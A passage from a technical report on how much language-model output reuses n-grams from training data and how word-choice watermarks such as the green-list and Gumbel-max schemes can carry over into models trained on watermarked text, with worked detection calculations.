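| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% | 53 tokens for OLMo 3 |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matching texts that this model generated without a prompt, and 72 contained coding exercises or other code. The 1.9% figure is for DFM Decoder, which mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt, so little of its output could be copied from the English corpus. When the prompts were everyday sentences, the long matches included Bible passages and reading-comprehension texts.

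Pythia also generated text without a prompt. If prompting affects it as it does OLMo 3, it would copy fewer long passages when given an ordinary sentence as a prompt than the figures above suggest.

Repetition in the training data makes copying more likely, but a model can also copy passages that appear there only once. Counting only such passages, Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6% of Comma's unprompted texts contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens.

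These figures are for the longest match in each text, not n-novelty. A text whose longest match is 15 tokens contains no old 16-grams, but at least eleven of its 5-grams are old, and nearly all of them could be. The study covers only base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, and Barmina and colleagues caution against applying the results to chatbots.

### Chatbots and the web

Aerni and colleagues searched for web text in chatbot output, using 3,696 ordinary prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including short stories, film reviews and tutorials. They measured the overlap rate, which is the share of characters inside matches of at least 50 characters. The average ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in two large collections of real conversations with older models.

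The type of writing affected overlap more than the model did. Explanatory text had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and the average for encyclopedia articles was over 27%. The human comparison texts had a median overlap of zero for all three types of writing tested. Nearly every chatbot answer contained a 30-character match, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest matches included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, from Claude 3 Opus, and 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server, from Claude 3 Haiku. For six of the nine models, the longest match contained code, although none of the prompts explicitly asked for any.

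These rates can't be compared with the Pythia results because they count characters inside matches, not whole n-grams. They also don't cover runs of two or three tokens, which are far shorter than 50 characters.

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced a "Creativity Index", which measures novelty by word rather than by n-gram. The index is the sum, over a range of minimum lengths L, of the share of words that are not part of any matching run of L or more words. For example, if a ten-word text begins with a six-word run that is on the web and has no other matches, two of its six 5-grams match, so its 5-gram novelty is 67%. But six of its ten words are inside a match of at least five words, so its score at L = 5 is 40%.

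Professional writers scored 66% higher than the models on average, with gaps of 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. The models were GPT-3, ChatGPT and three others of that generation, and each continued from the opening sentence of a human work. These percentages compare scores summed over many n-gram lengths, so they don't mean that people write 66% more new n-grams. At L = 11, the gap between human novels and the output of OLMo's assistant version was only 3.7 percentage points.

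Lu and colleagues also measured how many web documents it took to cover half of a text, this time counting close paraphrases as matches. The average was 13 for a model's text and 41 for a human's.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, appear to contradict this, because they found that human writing overlapped most with the web. They took the openings of news articles, college essays, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces, and compared the human continuations with ones of similar length by base models and their assistant-trained versions. At each word, they measured the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a collection of text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. In all five types of writing, the human text had the longest average matches, followed by the base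 models and then the assistants.

This average equals the mean NNSL, counted in words, because the lengths of the longest matches starting at each position add up to the same total as the lengths of the longest matches ending at each position.

The high human scores probably reflect the choice of human texts, which came from existing public datasets. The collection may well contain some of the same articles, or others from the same source, and Anand and colleagues attribute the high scores to this shared source. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, removed web documents that copied or quoted the human work before scoring it. The comparison between base models and assistants is more reliable, because neither model's text had been published.

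### Does assistant training make text more original?

Studies disagree on whether assistant training makes a model's output more or less new. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average. Anand and colleagues found less overlap with the web after assistant training. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the assistant version of OLMo-7B produced more new n-grams than the base version in all three of their tasks. In the poetry task, the share of new 5-grams rose from 41% to 71%.

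Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anand and colleagues also searched a general collection and found that assistants copy less than base models. The models and tasks also differ, and Padmakumar and colleagues compared only one pair of models. Most of the evidence suggests that assistants write somewhat more new n-grams than base models, but it is too mixed to be sure.

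### New wording and new ideas

All these measurements count new n-grams, which need not express new ideas. For example, GPT-2 wrote "752th", which was new only because it is wrong. McCoy and colleagues judged that 7.2% of GPT-2's new words had meanings that clearly didn't suit their context, compared with 0.1% of the new words in human text.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* tested this objection with 26 professional writers, who rated expressions in passages by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original, meaningful and appropriate in context. The study scored n-gram novelty by how surprising each word was, given the words before it and the counts in the training corpus. Writers did not find the most novel quarter of expressions creative in about 91% of ratings. GPT-5 had a character say prayers "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored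 very high for novelty but made no sense to the writers in context. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", from a human story.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it may seem, because the writers found only about 7% of all expressions original, so most expressions in any group would fail the test. An expression's odds of counting as creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. N-gram novelty does indicate creativity, but too weakly to be a good way to judge a single sentence.

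Paraphrase is another problem because it can express an old idea in new n-grams. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, first released in October 2025, compares meanings instead. The researchers split the output of two small open models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. For each chunk, they found the passage closest in meaning in the model's training corpus, then divided the similarity score by the typical score for human writing. A result of 1 means the chunk is as close to the corpus as human text typically is, and a higher result means it is less novel.

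When the models continued 1,000 tokens of human text, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Both were closer to their training data when they wrote without a prompt. Assistant training generally made the models' answers more novel in meaning, which agrees with the n-gram results of Padmakumar and colleagues. For example, asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 replied that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, while the assistant version warned of a blockage and scored 0.51. However, similarity of meaning in a passage of 50 tokens or more is very weak evidence of which 2-grams it contains.

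An n-gram that appears in the training data was not necessarily copied from it, since anyone who writes English reuses most of its common word pairs. In the study by Barmina and colleagues, even the human-written prompt sentences, none of which occurred in full in the training data, contained a matching run of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average. Matches of this length are therefore weak evidence that a model memorized a particular document. Long exact matches are much better evidence of copying. Barmina and colleagues cite an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which OLMo 2 32B had to continue texts exactly as the originals did. For continuations of 10 tokens, the model succeeded about a quarter as often with texts it had never seen as with texts from its training data. For 50 tokens, it succeeded with 0.74% of the training texts and only 0.02% of the others.

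A model can build most of its ordinary sentences from word pairs it has seen before and still follow an unfamiliar rule, so the reuse of short n-grams does not show that it can only recombine familiar phrases. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models without showing them any examples. The correct answers often went against familiar patterns of wording, yet some models gave translations that matched the answer key exactly.

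Neither objection matters much for a word-choice watermark. The test counts which tokens follow which, so the quality of a phrase doesn't affect its usefulness as evidence.

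## What raises or lowers the share of new n-grams

Under pure sampling, 93% of the 10-grams Pythia-12B wrote were new. A different decoding method lowered that share to about 70%. Model size, repetition in the training data, the prompt and assistant training may also change how much text a model reuses, but the evidence for these effects is weaker and sometimes conflicting.

### Decoding

Merrill and colleagues repeated their measurement on Pythia-12B with a range of decoding methods, again without a prompt. At a temperature of 0.5, 71% of the 10-grams were new, compared with 69% at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. The table gives the non-novel suffix length (NNSL), the length of the longest match ending at each token.

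| Decoding method | Mean NNSL | Longest match (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.1 | 4.34 | 375 |
| Pure sampling | 6.19 | 376 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
| Temperature 0 | 8.40 | 19 |
| Top-k, k = 160 | 8.17 | 386 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 11.34 | 507 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 9.69 | 902 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 15.02 | 992 |
| Beam search, 8 candidates | 192.03 | 408 |
| Human text (later Reddit posts and papers) | 4.74 | 66 |

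Every method that favours probable tokens lengthened the average match. The earlier example, "The weather today was cold and", shows why. Suppose the training corpus contains this phrase followed by "grey", "wet" and "windy", but never by "dark" or "still". The chance of picking one of the two unseen continuations is 15% under pure sampling, 4.4% at a temperature of 0.5, and zero under top-k with k = 2. These differences compound over a run of tokens. If every position were like this one, the chance that ten choices in a row would all follow the corpus would be 20% under pure sampling and 64% at a temperature of 0.5.

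The figures for temperature 0 and beam search each describe a single text, because these methods involve no chance and, without a prompt, produce the same document every time. The document from beam search with eight candidates contains a 408-token passage from the training data, and almost none of its n-grams are new, even at n = 100. That passage accounts for less than half of the mean of 192, so much of the rest of the document must also consist of long matches. When Merrill and colleagues added prompts, which made the documents differ, beam search still reduced novelty but no longer copied on this scale.

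Small differences in mean NNSL between the other settings are weak evidence that the settings differ, because one fully copied document out of 500 raises the mean by about one. This may be why the mean for top-p was slightly lower at p = 0.9 (8.85) than at p = 0.95 (9.69).

Temperature has a less regular effect on short n-grams, which matter most for a word-choice watermark. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the temperature of OLMo-7B, an open model, on three tasks. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of new 4-grams in children's stories from 11% to 15%, but slightly reduced it in lines of poetry (21% to 20%) and in solutions to practical problems (31% to 29%). At temperatures above 1, the share rose in all three tasks. For ChatGPT, Lu and colleagues found that changing p in top-p sampling did not significantly change their Creativity Index. Assistant-trained models may already put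 most of the probability on a few tokens, which would leave little probability for top-p to remove.

### The trade-off with quality

McCoy and colleagues tried 12 decoding settings on each of their four models and found that every change that increased novelty also increased perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

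perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2 to score the Wikipedia models' text, and one of the Wikipedia models to score GPT-2's. They treated low perplexity as a rough sign of quality because collecting human ratings for 48 combinations was beyond the scope of their project. They admit perplexity is a poor substitute. Text that keeps repeating one sentence has very low perplexity, and an apt but unexpected word raises it. The measure is also partly circular, because a scoring model gives familiar sequences high probabilities, so text made of common n-grams gets a low perplexity regardless of its quality. Some of the trade-off would therefore appear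 even if quality never changed.

With top-p sampling at p = 0.95, GPT-2 came close to human text in both perplexity (93.7, compared with 89.4 for human text) and capped duplication score (4.41, compared with 4.47). None of the models trained on Wikipedia came close on both. McCoy and colleagues suspect the reason is GPT-2's much larger training set, but they note that ordinary web text may be easier to match than edited Wikipedia articles.

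Padmakumar and colleagues instead had GPT-4o grade each answer. The table shows the share of new 5-grams in OLMo-7B's output, followed by the average grade on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Temperature | Stories: new / grade | Poetry: new / grade | Problems: new / grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% / 74 | 36% / 24 | 50% / 41 |
| 0.75 | 32% / 79 | 35% / 37 | 51% / 45 |
| 1 | 37% / 77 | 41% / 39 | 52% / 46 |
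| 1.5 | 48% / 56 | 49% / 36 | 60% / 37 |
| 2 | 55% / 28 | 55% / 31 | 70% / 29 |

As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1, both novelty and quality increased in all three tasks, most obviously in poetry. Above 1, greater novelty clearly came with lower quality. So the trade-off that McCoy and colleagues found at every setting may be partly due to their use of perplexity to measure quality. GPT-4o's grades are also an imperfect measure, with a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.62 with human grades.

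*Death of the Novel(ty)* provides better evidence on quality, though its professional writers judged single expressions, not decoding methods. For each standard deviation increase in an expression's n-gram novelty, the odds that they judged it to fit its context fell by 16% in stories by OLMo and by 38% in stories by the larger and newer OLMo-2. In published fiction by humans, novelty and fit were unrelated.

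### Model size

Larger Pythia models reused more of their training data. Mean NNSL was 4.18 for the model with 70 million parameters, 5.07 at one billion and 6.19 at 12 billion, and the share of new n-grams fell at every length. Merrill and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more capacity to memorize. The effect is modest, since a model about 170 times larger had matches only two tokens longer on average. More than two fifths of that increase came between 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Half a dozen copied passages of a few hundred tokens would be enough to explain that part of the increase.

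McCoy and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found no clear effect of model size. The largest model wrote the most new n-grams, but the second smallest wrote more than the second largest.

The studies may disagree because GPT-2's largest version is only about 12 times the size of its smallest. The Pile is also larger than GPT-2's training set, and Merrill and colleagues used a version with its duplicates left in, so the Pythia models had more repeated text to memorize.

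The decoding method may also affect the share of new n-grams. Under pure sampling, a small model often picks an improbable token and drifts into nonsense, which is full of new n-grams. Larger models do this less, so they could score as less novel only because they write more coherently. McCoy and colleagues used top-40 sampling, which prevents many of these improbable choices in models of every size.

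The results of Padmakumar and colleagues also cast doubt on a general effect of model size, at least for short n-grams. OLMo-7B wrote about the same share of new 5-grams as OLMo-1B in two tasks and a larger share in the third, poetry (41% against 32%). Pythia-12B was within four percentage points of Pythia-6.9B on all three tasks, and slightly higher on two. Lu and colleagues found no consistent trend with size in two families of chat models. But *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, which compares meanings, reports that the larger SmolLM2 model stayed closer to its training data than the smaller one in all three of its tasks (question answering, mathematics and rewriting). The older SmolLM models showed no clear difference.

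A model's size affects how closely its predictions follow short n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues took more than 1,400 snapshots of models and compared the probabilities they gave to words against the n-gram counts in their training data. Early in training, the probabilities correlated most strongly with the frequency of single words, then with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. The correlations with shorter n-grams then weakened, more so in larger models. Larger models don't necessarily write more new 2-grams, though, because a word that suits the whole paragraph will usually still form a familiar pair with the word before it.

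### Frequency in the training data

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether a model completes an n-gram more easily when the n-gram occurs in its training data. They measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. (The paper's formula omits the logarithm.) They ran Pythia-12B on 5,000 held-out documents and, for each n, compared tokens that end an n-gram found in the training corpus with tokens whose preceding n − 1 tokens occur there in sequence but whose full n-gram does not.

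Loss was lower for n-grams from the training data than for new ones at every length, and roughly half as high above n = 10. Halving the loss takes the square root of the probability, so a token's probability would rise from 4% to 20%. Among n-grams from the training data, more frequent ones had lower loss. These results support the explanation for the effect of decoding, because familiar continuations are among the more probable tokens, which top-k and top-p keep.

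A continuation may be both common and easy to predict without one causing the other. Anyone who knows English can guess that "day" follows "at the end of the", and the full phrase is also very likely to appear in any large corpus. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that n-grams from the training data may be easier to predict for other reasons, but don't consider this a significant problem. They did check whether a token's position in the document could explain the result, and found that unlikely.

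The comparison is especially hard to interpret for long n-grams. At n = 50, a token in the second group comes exactly where a text departs from the training data after matching it for 49 tokens. Such a token is hard to predict almost by definition, and often it will be part of a changed name or date in a standard form. Many long matches in the first group probably come from held-out documents that have duplicates in the training set, so the model may have memorized the whole document. Both problems widen the gap, so the halved loss overstates the effect of training on an n-gram by itself. Planting a random string a chosen number of times avoids these problems, because only training could make such a string predictable.

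Even very short sequences differ greatly in frequency. The Pile contains "a)" about 25 million times and "d)" 11 million times. Merrill and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests comparing the probabilities of such labels may partly measure how common each label is.

### Prompts

A prompt from the training data makes long copies more likely but barely changes the rest of the output. When Merrill and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the first 100 tokens of a training document, mean NNSL rose from 6.19 to 7.56. The median did not change, and the curves of n-novelty looked almost identical for all prompt lengths. With prompts of one token and ten tokens, the means were 5.83 and 6.21. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the prompts as coming from the held-out set. Since that set has so many duplicates, the difference may be smaller than it sounds.)

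The longest match after a 100-token prompt was 976 tokens. One match of that length raises the mean over 500 documents by about 0.95, so a single document that almost entirely reproduced existing text could account for about two thirds of the increase. This fits with Barmina and colleagues' results for prompts taken from training documents. McCoy and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, used prompts from other human text and found no clear effect of prompt length.

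The type of writing a prompt asks for affects the share of new n-grams much more than a request for originality does. Aerni and colleagues found a difference between explanatory and creative text. Lu and colleagues told ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" and saw no significant change.

Padmakumar and colleagues also told OLMo-7B's assistant version what they meant by novelty. The share of new 5-grams rose from 42% to 45% in stories but fell from 56% to 52% in the practical problems, and the grades fell in all three tasks. They also tried "denial prompting", which bans the main ideas of the model's previous answers over three rounds, but it had similarly small effects on novelty and also lowered the grades. Giving the base version unusually novel examples worked somewhat better for poetry and practical problems, where both novelty and grades rose.

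### Assistant training

Assistant training can improve novelty and quality together, unlike a higher temperature. In all three tasks, the assistant version of OLMo-7B wrote more new n-grams than the base version and got higher grades. The gain in new 5-grams was small for stories (37% to 42%) and practical problems (52% to 56%), and largest for poetry. Padmakumar and colleagues note that the poetry task closely resembles the examples used in assistant training, which may explain the larger gain.

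Lu and colleagues found the opposite, a 30% fall in the Creativity Index, which is especially puzzling because OLMo was one of their three models. The fall was only 9% when they also counted close paraphrases as matches. They suggest the models had learned a style of wording that people prefer, which would affect exact matches most.

In the semantic-similarity study, the assistant versions of SmolLM2 produced text further from the training data than the base versions did in all three tasks. For the older SmolLM, the difference was clear only for the factual questions. To keep nonsense from counting as novel, the researchers used only correct answers to the mathematics problems and factual questions, and rewrites that overlapped enough with a reference.

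Some of the examples raise doubts about the scores, though. On one mathematics problem, the base and assistant versions of SmolLM2 gave the same solution in nearly the same words, but the base version scored 1.31 and the assistant version 0.73 (a lower score means more novelty). When asked how many people are in its family, the assistant version replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and scored 0.52. This stock answer from assistant training counted as novel because the search covered only the pretraining corpus.

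There is no good n-gram evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall they found to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they compared base models with finished assistants, so their figures combine every stage of training. OLMo's assistant version learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimization, which needs no reinforcement learning. The semantic-similarity study does not establish whether the examples or the later optimization made its models more novel. None of these comparisons covers the newer reasoning models, for which reinforcement learning is a much larger part of training.

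## Why a watermark travels only in repeated n-grams

A word-choice watermark in training data can carry over to a model's output only because language models reuse so many short n-grams. The watermark favours different words after each short run of tokens, so a model trained on watermarked text can pass on the bias only by repeating short sequences from that text.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list watermark. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and needs a next token. The program that runs the model then takes these steps:

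1. It reads the window, which is the last k tokens. With k = 2, the window is "cold and".
2. It feeds the window and the secret key into a hash function. This produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same window and key.
3. It uses that number to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ (gamma).
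4. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token and converts the logits into probabilities as usual.
5. It samples the next token from these probabilities, moves the window along by one token and starts again.

The hash function can be quite simple. Sander and colleagues use one that starts at zero. For each token in the window, it multiplies the running total by the key, adds the token's number in the vocabulary, and keeps the remainder after division by a very large number. In an example with small, invented numbers, the key is 37, the divisor is 101, and "cold", "warm" and "and" are tokens 12, 13 and 5. The window "cold and" gives 12 × 37 + 5 = 449, which leaves a remainder of 45. The window "warm and" gives 486, which leaves 82. The random number generator produces two unrelated lists when started from 45 and from 82.

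Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ. The table uses the same five-token vocabulary as before, with γ = 0.4, δ = 2, and a green list for "cold and" that contains "wet" and "still".

| Next token | List | Model's probability | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | red | 40% | 12.4% |
| wet | green | 30% | 68.5% |
| windy | red | 15% | 4.6% |
| dark | red | 10% | 3.1% |
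| still | green | 5% | 11.4% |

The chance of a green token rises from 35% to 80%. In general, if the green tokens have a combined probability P, the watermark raises it to Pe^δ / (Pe^δ + 1 − P).

The boost has little effect when one token is almost certain. If "Obama" follows "Barack" with a probability of 99% and is red, while every alternative is green, a δ of 2 lowers its probability only to 93%. A simpler watermark in the same paper bans red tokens, so the model sometimes cannot write "Barack Obama".

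Detecting the watermark requires the key and the text, but not the model. For each token, the detector works out the green list from the window and checks whether the token is on it. If someone wrote N tokens without knowing the key, the number of green ones, S, should be about γN, with a standard deviation of √(Nγ(1 − γ)). The detector reports how many standard deviations the count is above that:

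z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' opening example, a passage has 36 tokens and γ = 0.25. On average, nine tokens would be green by chance, but 28 are. They use the normal approximation to get a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The exact binomial formula, which Sander and colleagues and *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) use, gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Both values are very strong evidence of a watermark, but the normal approximation is unreliable for extreme results in short texts.

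The detector should count each scored tuple (the window plus the token that follows it) only once. Otherwise, if "Obama" is green after "Barack", the detector would count another green token each time the full name appeared in a human-written biography.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of two or three tokens for this scheme. With a window of k tokens, changing one token replaces the green lists for the next k, so a longer window makes the watermark more fragile. A shorter window makes it easier to crack. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an attacker trying all combinations in the detector to find every green list would need to submit about 2.5 billion tokens for k = 1 and 125 trillion for k = 2. With the recommended windows, a scored tuple is three or four tokens long. New n-grams start to become common in model output at that length, which makes it harder for the watermark to carry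 over.

### The Gumbel-max rule

The other standard watermark leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed it in 2023, and *TextSeal* builds on it. The window and the key together give every token v in the vocabulary a number R(v) between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If p(v) is the model's probability for v, the program writes the token with the largest value of

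R(v)^(1/p(v))

The table applies this to the same choice, with invented values of R. The last column repeats the calculation with the model at a temperature of 0.5.

| Next token | Model's probability | R | R^(1/p) | R^(1/p) at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 40% | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| wet | 30% | 0.62 | 0.20 | **0.22** |
| windy | 15% | 0.88 | **0.43** | 0.20 |
| dark | 10% | 0.41 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
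| still | 5% | 0.90 | 0.12 | almost 0 |

At the normal temperature, the program writes "windy". The token "still" has a slightly higher R, but it is too improbable to win.

Averaged over all possible keys, each token v is chosen with exactly the probability p(v) that the model gives it. The quantity −ln R(v) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. Dividing it by p(v) gives the waiting time for an event that happens p(v) times per minute on average. The chosen token has the largest R(v)^(1/p(v)), which means it has the shortest wait. The probability that a given event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the model's probabilities, which sum to 1, so for token v this probability is p(v).

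The guarantee holds only for an average over keys, but the owner of a model marks all of its text with the same key (or, in *TextSeal*, with two keys that alternate at random). Under that key, "windy" has an R of 0.88 every time the window is "cold and", while "dark" has 0.41. The marked text therefore contains "cold and windy" too often, and a model that trains on it can learn to produce the phrase too often as well.

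The watermark detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in a text. The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and higher in marked text. In the example, "windy" scores 2.12. At a temperature of 0.5, the model picks "wet" instead, which scores only 0.97 and so is no evidence of a watermark. Lowering the temperature gives the model's preferences more weight and the key less, which helps explain why models trained on low-temperature text show only a faint trace of the watermark.

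Google's SynthID, which marks text from Gemini, chooses tokens through a tournament between numbers that also come from a key and a window. The explanation below applies to all three watermarks, but it is easiest to follow for the green list.

### What the model can and cannot learn

Suppose a model trains on watermarked text in which "cold and wet" is common because "wet" is green after "cold and". The model later writes "warm and wet". The hash function gives "warm and" its own green list, and "wet" is on it with probability γ, like any other token. What the model learned about "cold and" doesn't make a green token more likely after "warm and".

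| Tuple the model writes | In the marked text? | Probability that the last token is green |
|---|---|---|
| cold and wet | yes | above γ |
| warm and wet | no, and neither is the window | γ |
| cold and snowy | no, but the window is | γ or slightly less |

The last row can be slightly below γ because marked text mostly uses green tokens after "cold and", so a token that never follows "cold and" in that text is slightly more likely to be red.

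There are two ways a model could show the bias after windows it was never trained on. First, the watermark could use the same green list everywhere, which amounts to a window of zero tokens. The model would then learn a general preference for certain words, but anyone could discover the list by counting words. Second, the model could learn the hash function and key from examples. Sander and colleagues rule out this second possibility by assuming an ideal hash function, whose outputs for different windows show no pattern. Their statistical test depends on the same assumption. If lists for different windows were related, a model that had never trained on watermarked text might not write green tokens at the rate γ, and the p-values would be wrong.

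Longer windows repeat less often. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion windows of two tokens and about six quintillion windows of four. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones far outnumber those in any modest collection of text. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 14 million tokens, which cannot contain more than about 14 million different windows. They found weaker traces of the watermark with longer windows and give two reasons. Longer sequences of tokens repeat less often in the training data, so the model memorizes them less well, and sequences from the marked text make up a smaller share of the model's later output.

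### Do reused tuples come from the marked text?

Since only 8% of Pythia-12B's 2-grams were new, up to 92% could carry a watermark with a one-token window. However, Merrill and colleagues searched the whole training corpus, and usually only a small part of a corpus is watermarked. The 14 million tokens in Sander and colleagues' fine-tuning data would make up about 0.004% of the Pile. A model could reuse 92% of its 2-grams and take nearly all of them from the other 99.996%. One minus the n-novelty is therefore only an upper limit on the share of a model's n-grams that could carry the watermark, and probably a very loose one. A better measure would be the share of n-grams that occur in the watermarked text. Anyone who has that text could easily calculate this share with the same search tools.

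The overlap is larger than 0.004% because any sample of a few million English tokens contains "one of the" and thousands of other common phrases. These phrases make up a good part of what a model writes.

Chang and colleagues found some evidence that repetition matters when they trained students on watermarked answers from four teacher models. A test that counts favoured tokens had its lowest detection rate, 18%, with the students of gpt-oss-120B, which repeated only 65% of their two-word contexts. It had its highest rate, 93%, with the students of Llama-3.1-8B, which repeated 92% of these contexts. Ranking the teachers by the length of their answers did not give the same order as ranking them by detection rate. Four teachers are too few to be sure of the cause, but the result is what one would expect if the test gains evidence only from repeated contexts.

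### Do they carry the bias?

Common phrases are likely to occur in the marked text, but they also occur in a lot of unmarked text, from which the model learns their ordinary frequencies. Suppose "cold and" appears 1,000 times in the training data, 100 of them in marked text. Using the probabilities from the green-list example, a green token follows 80% of the time in the marked text and 35% of the time elsewhere. A model that learned the average would write a green token 39.5% of the time, which is 4.5 percentage points above the unmarked rate, compared with 45 points in the marked text.

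In this example, 39.5% is also slightly below the γ of 40%. Judged by this window alone, the model looks as if it had never trained on marked text. This is because the two green tokens were rather improbable to begin with. After other windows, the green tokens will be more probable than average, and these differences cancel out over many windows. So nobody can test for a watermark by checking how a model completes a handful of phrases.

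Real models don't simply average their training texts. Fine-tuning comes last and often uses a small, uniform set of texts, so 100 marked examples at that stage may count for more than 900 unmarked ones from earlier training. A model can also learn that a bias belongs to one kind of text. If all the marked text answers mathematics problems, the model may show the bias mainly when answering mathematics problems. The watermark is therefore likely to be diluted most when a little marked text is scattered through a huge pretraining corpus, and least when a developer fine-tunes a model on another model's marked answers.

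Dilution affects rare tuples less. If a phrase occurs only in the marked text, the model learns how to continue it from that text alone. But the model will seldom write that phrase, so there will be few occurrences to count.

Another problem with predictable phrases is that the watermark barely affects them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and detected 98.4% of them. The passages they missed were mostly predictable and tended to be text the model had memorized. In one case, the model continued a sports story with the same words as the original article, and z was −1.13, which means slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also expect n-grams that repeat within a text to be predictable and to contribute little to the watermark.

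A tuple must be common enough for the model to write it again, but it must also leave a real choice of next token, or the key has nothing to influence. "Barack Obama" will recur, but it hardly carries a watermark. "Cold and wet" is a better candidate because it is a familiar phrase with several good alternatives. N-novelty does not distinguish between these two kinds of phrase. Pythia-12B reused 92% of 2-grams, but many of those are pieces of a single word, where the second token is often close to certain.

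### How much text a faint bias takes

Even if some tuples carry the bias, it may be too weak to detect in ordinary output. The formula for z gives the amount of text a tester would need to find it.

Let q be the share of scored tuples that come from the marked text, and let g be the amount by which training on it raised the green rate for those tuples. All the other tuples are green at the rate γ. Among N scored tokens, the expected number of green ones is then N(γ + qg), which is qgN more than chance. Dividing this excess by the standard deviation gives

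z = qgN / √(Nγ(1 − γ)) = qg √(N / (γ(1 − γ)))

Here is an invented example. Let γ be 0.25, let 1% of the tuples in the model's output come from marked text, and let training have raised their green rate by 0.10, from 25% to 35%. Then qg is 0.001, and the green rate in the whole output is 25.1% instead of 25%. A p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to a z of about 4.26. Solving for N gives

N = γ(1 − γ) × (z / qg)² = 0.1875 × (4.26 / 0.001)² ≈ 3.4 million

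A tester would have to score about 3.4 million tokens, the length of several dozen novels. Even then, the result would reach the threshold only about half the time, because the actual count varies around its expected value. Reaching it 95% of the time would take about 6.5 million tokens. If only 0.5% of the tuples came from marked text, both token counts would be four times as large.

By comparison, the watermark is easy to detect in text that the watermarked model wrote itself. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' passages, about 80% of the tokens were green, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With q = 1, g = 0.30 and γ = 0.5 in the same formula, detection takes about 50 tokens, or a couple of sentences.

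A tester can do far better by ignoring the tuples that carry no signal. Suppose the tester has a list of the windows in the marked text and scores only the tokens that follow one of them. If every tuple that passes this filter carries the bias, q becomes 1, and

N = 0.1875 × (4.26 / 0.10)² ≈ 340

Only 1% of the output passes the filter, so the model has to generate about 34,000 tokens to supply these 340. That is a hundredth of the 3.4 million needed without the filter. (With so few tokens, the normal curve is slightly too optimistic. The exact binomial p-value for the expected result, 119 green tokens out of 340, is about 0.000025, so a careful tester would want about 40 more.)

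Filtering helps because unmarked tuples add random variation but no signal. For a given amount of generated text, a perfect filter multiplies z by 1/√q, which is ten in this example. Sander and colleagues saw a smaller gain when 1% of the fine-tuning data was marked. After about 75,000 tokens, the p-value was around 10⁻¹² with a filter and 10⁻⁸ without one, or z of roughly 7.0 and 5.6. They prompted the model with questions from the marked data, so even the unfiltered answers probably contained many marked windows.

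A tester with open access can avoid most of this problem by scoring the model's predictions on marked text, a method Sander and colleagues call reading mode. The marked text supplies the windows, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

### Why more text may not help

In the formula, z grows with the square root of N, so a tester can detect any bias, however faint, by collecting more output, as long as the model keeps producing marked tuples that the tester has not yet counted. Each tuple counts only once, and the marked text contains a limited number of them.

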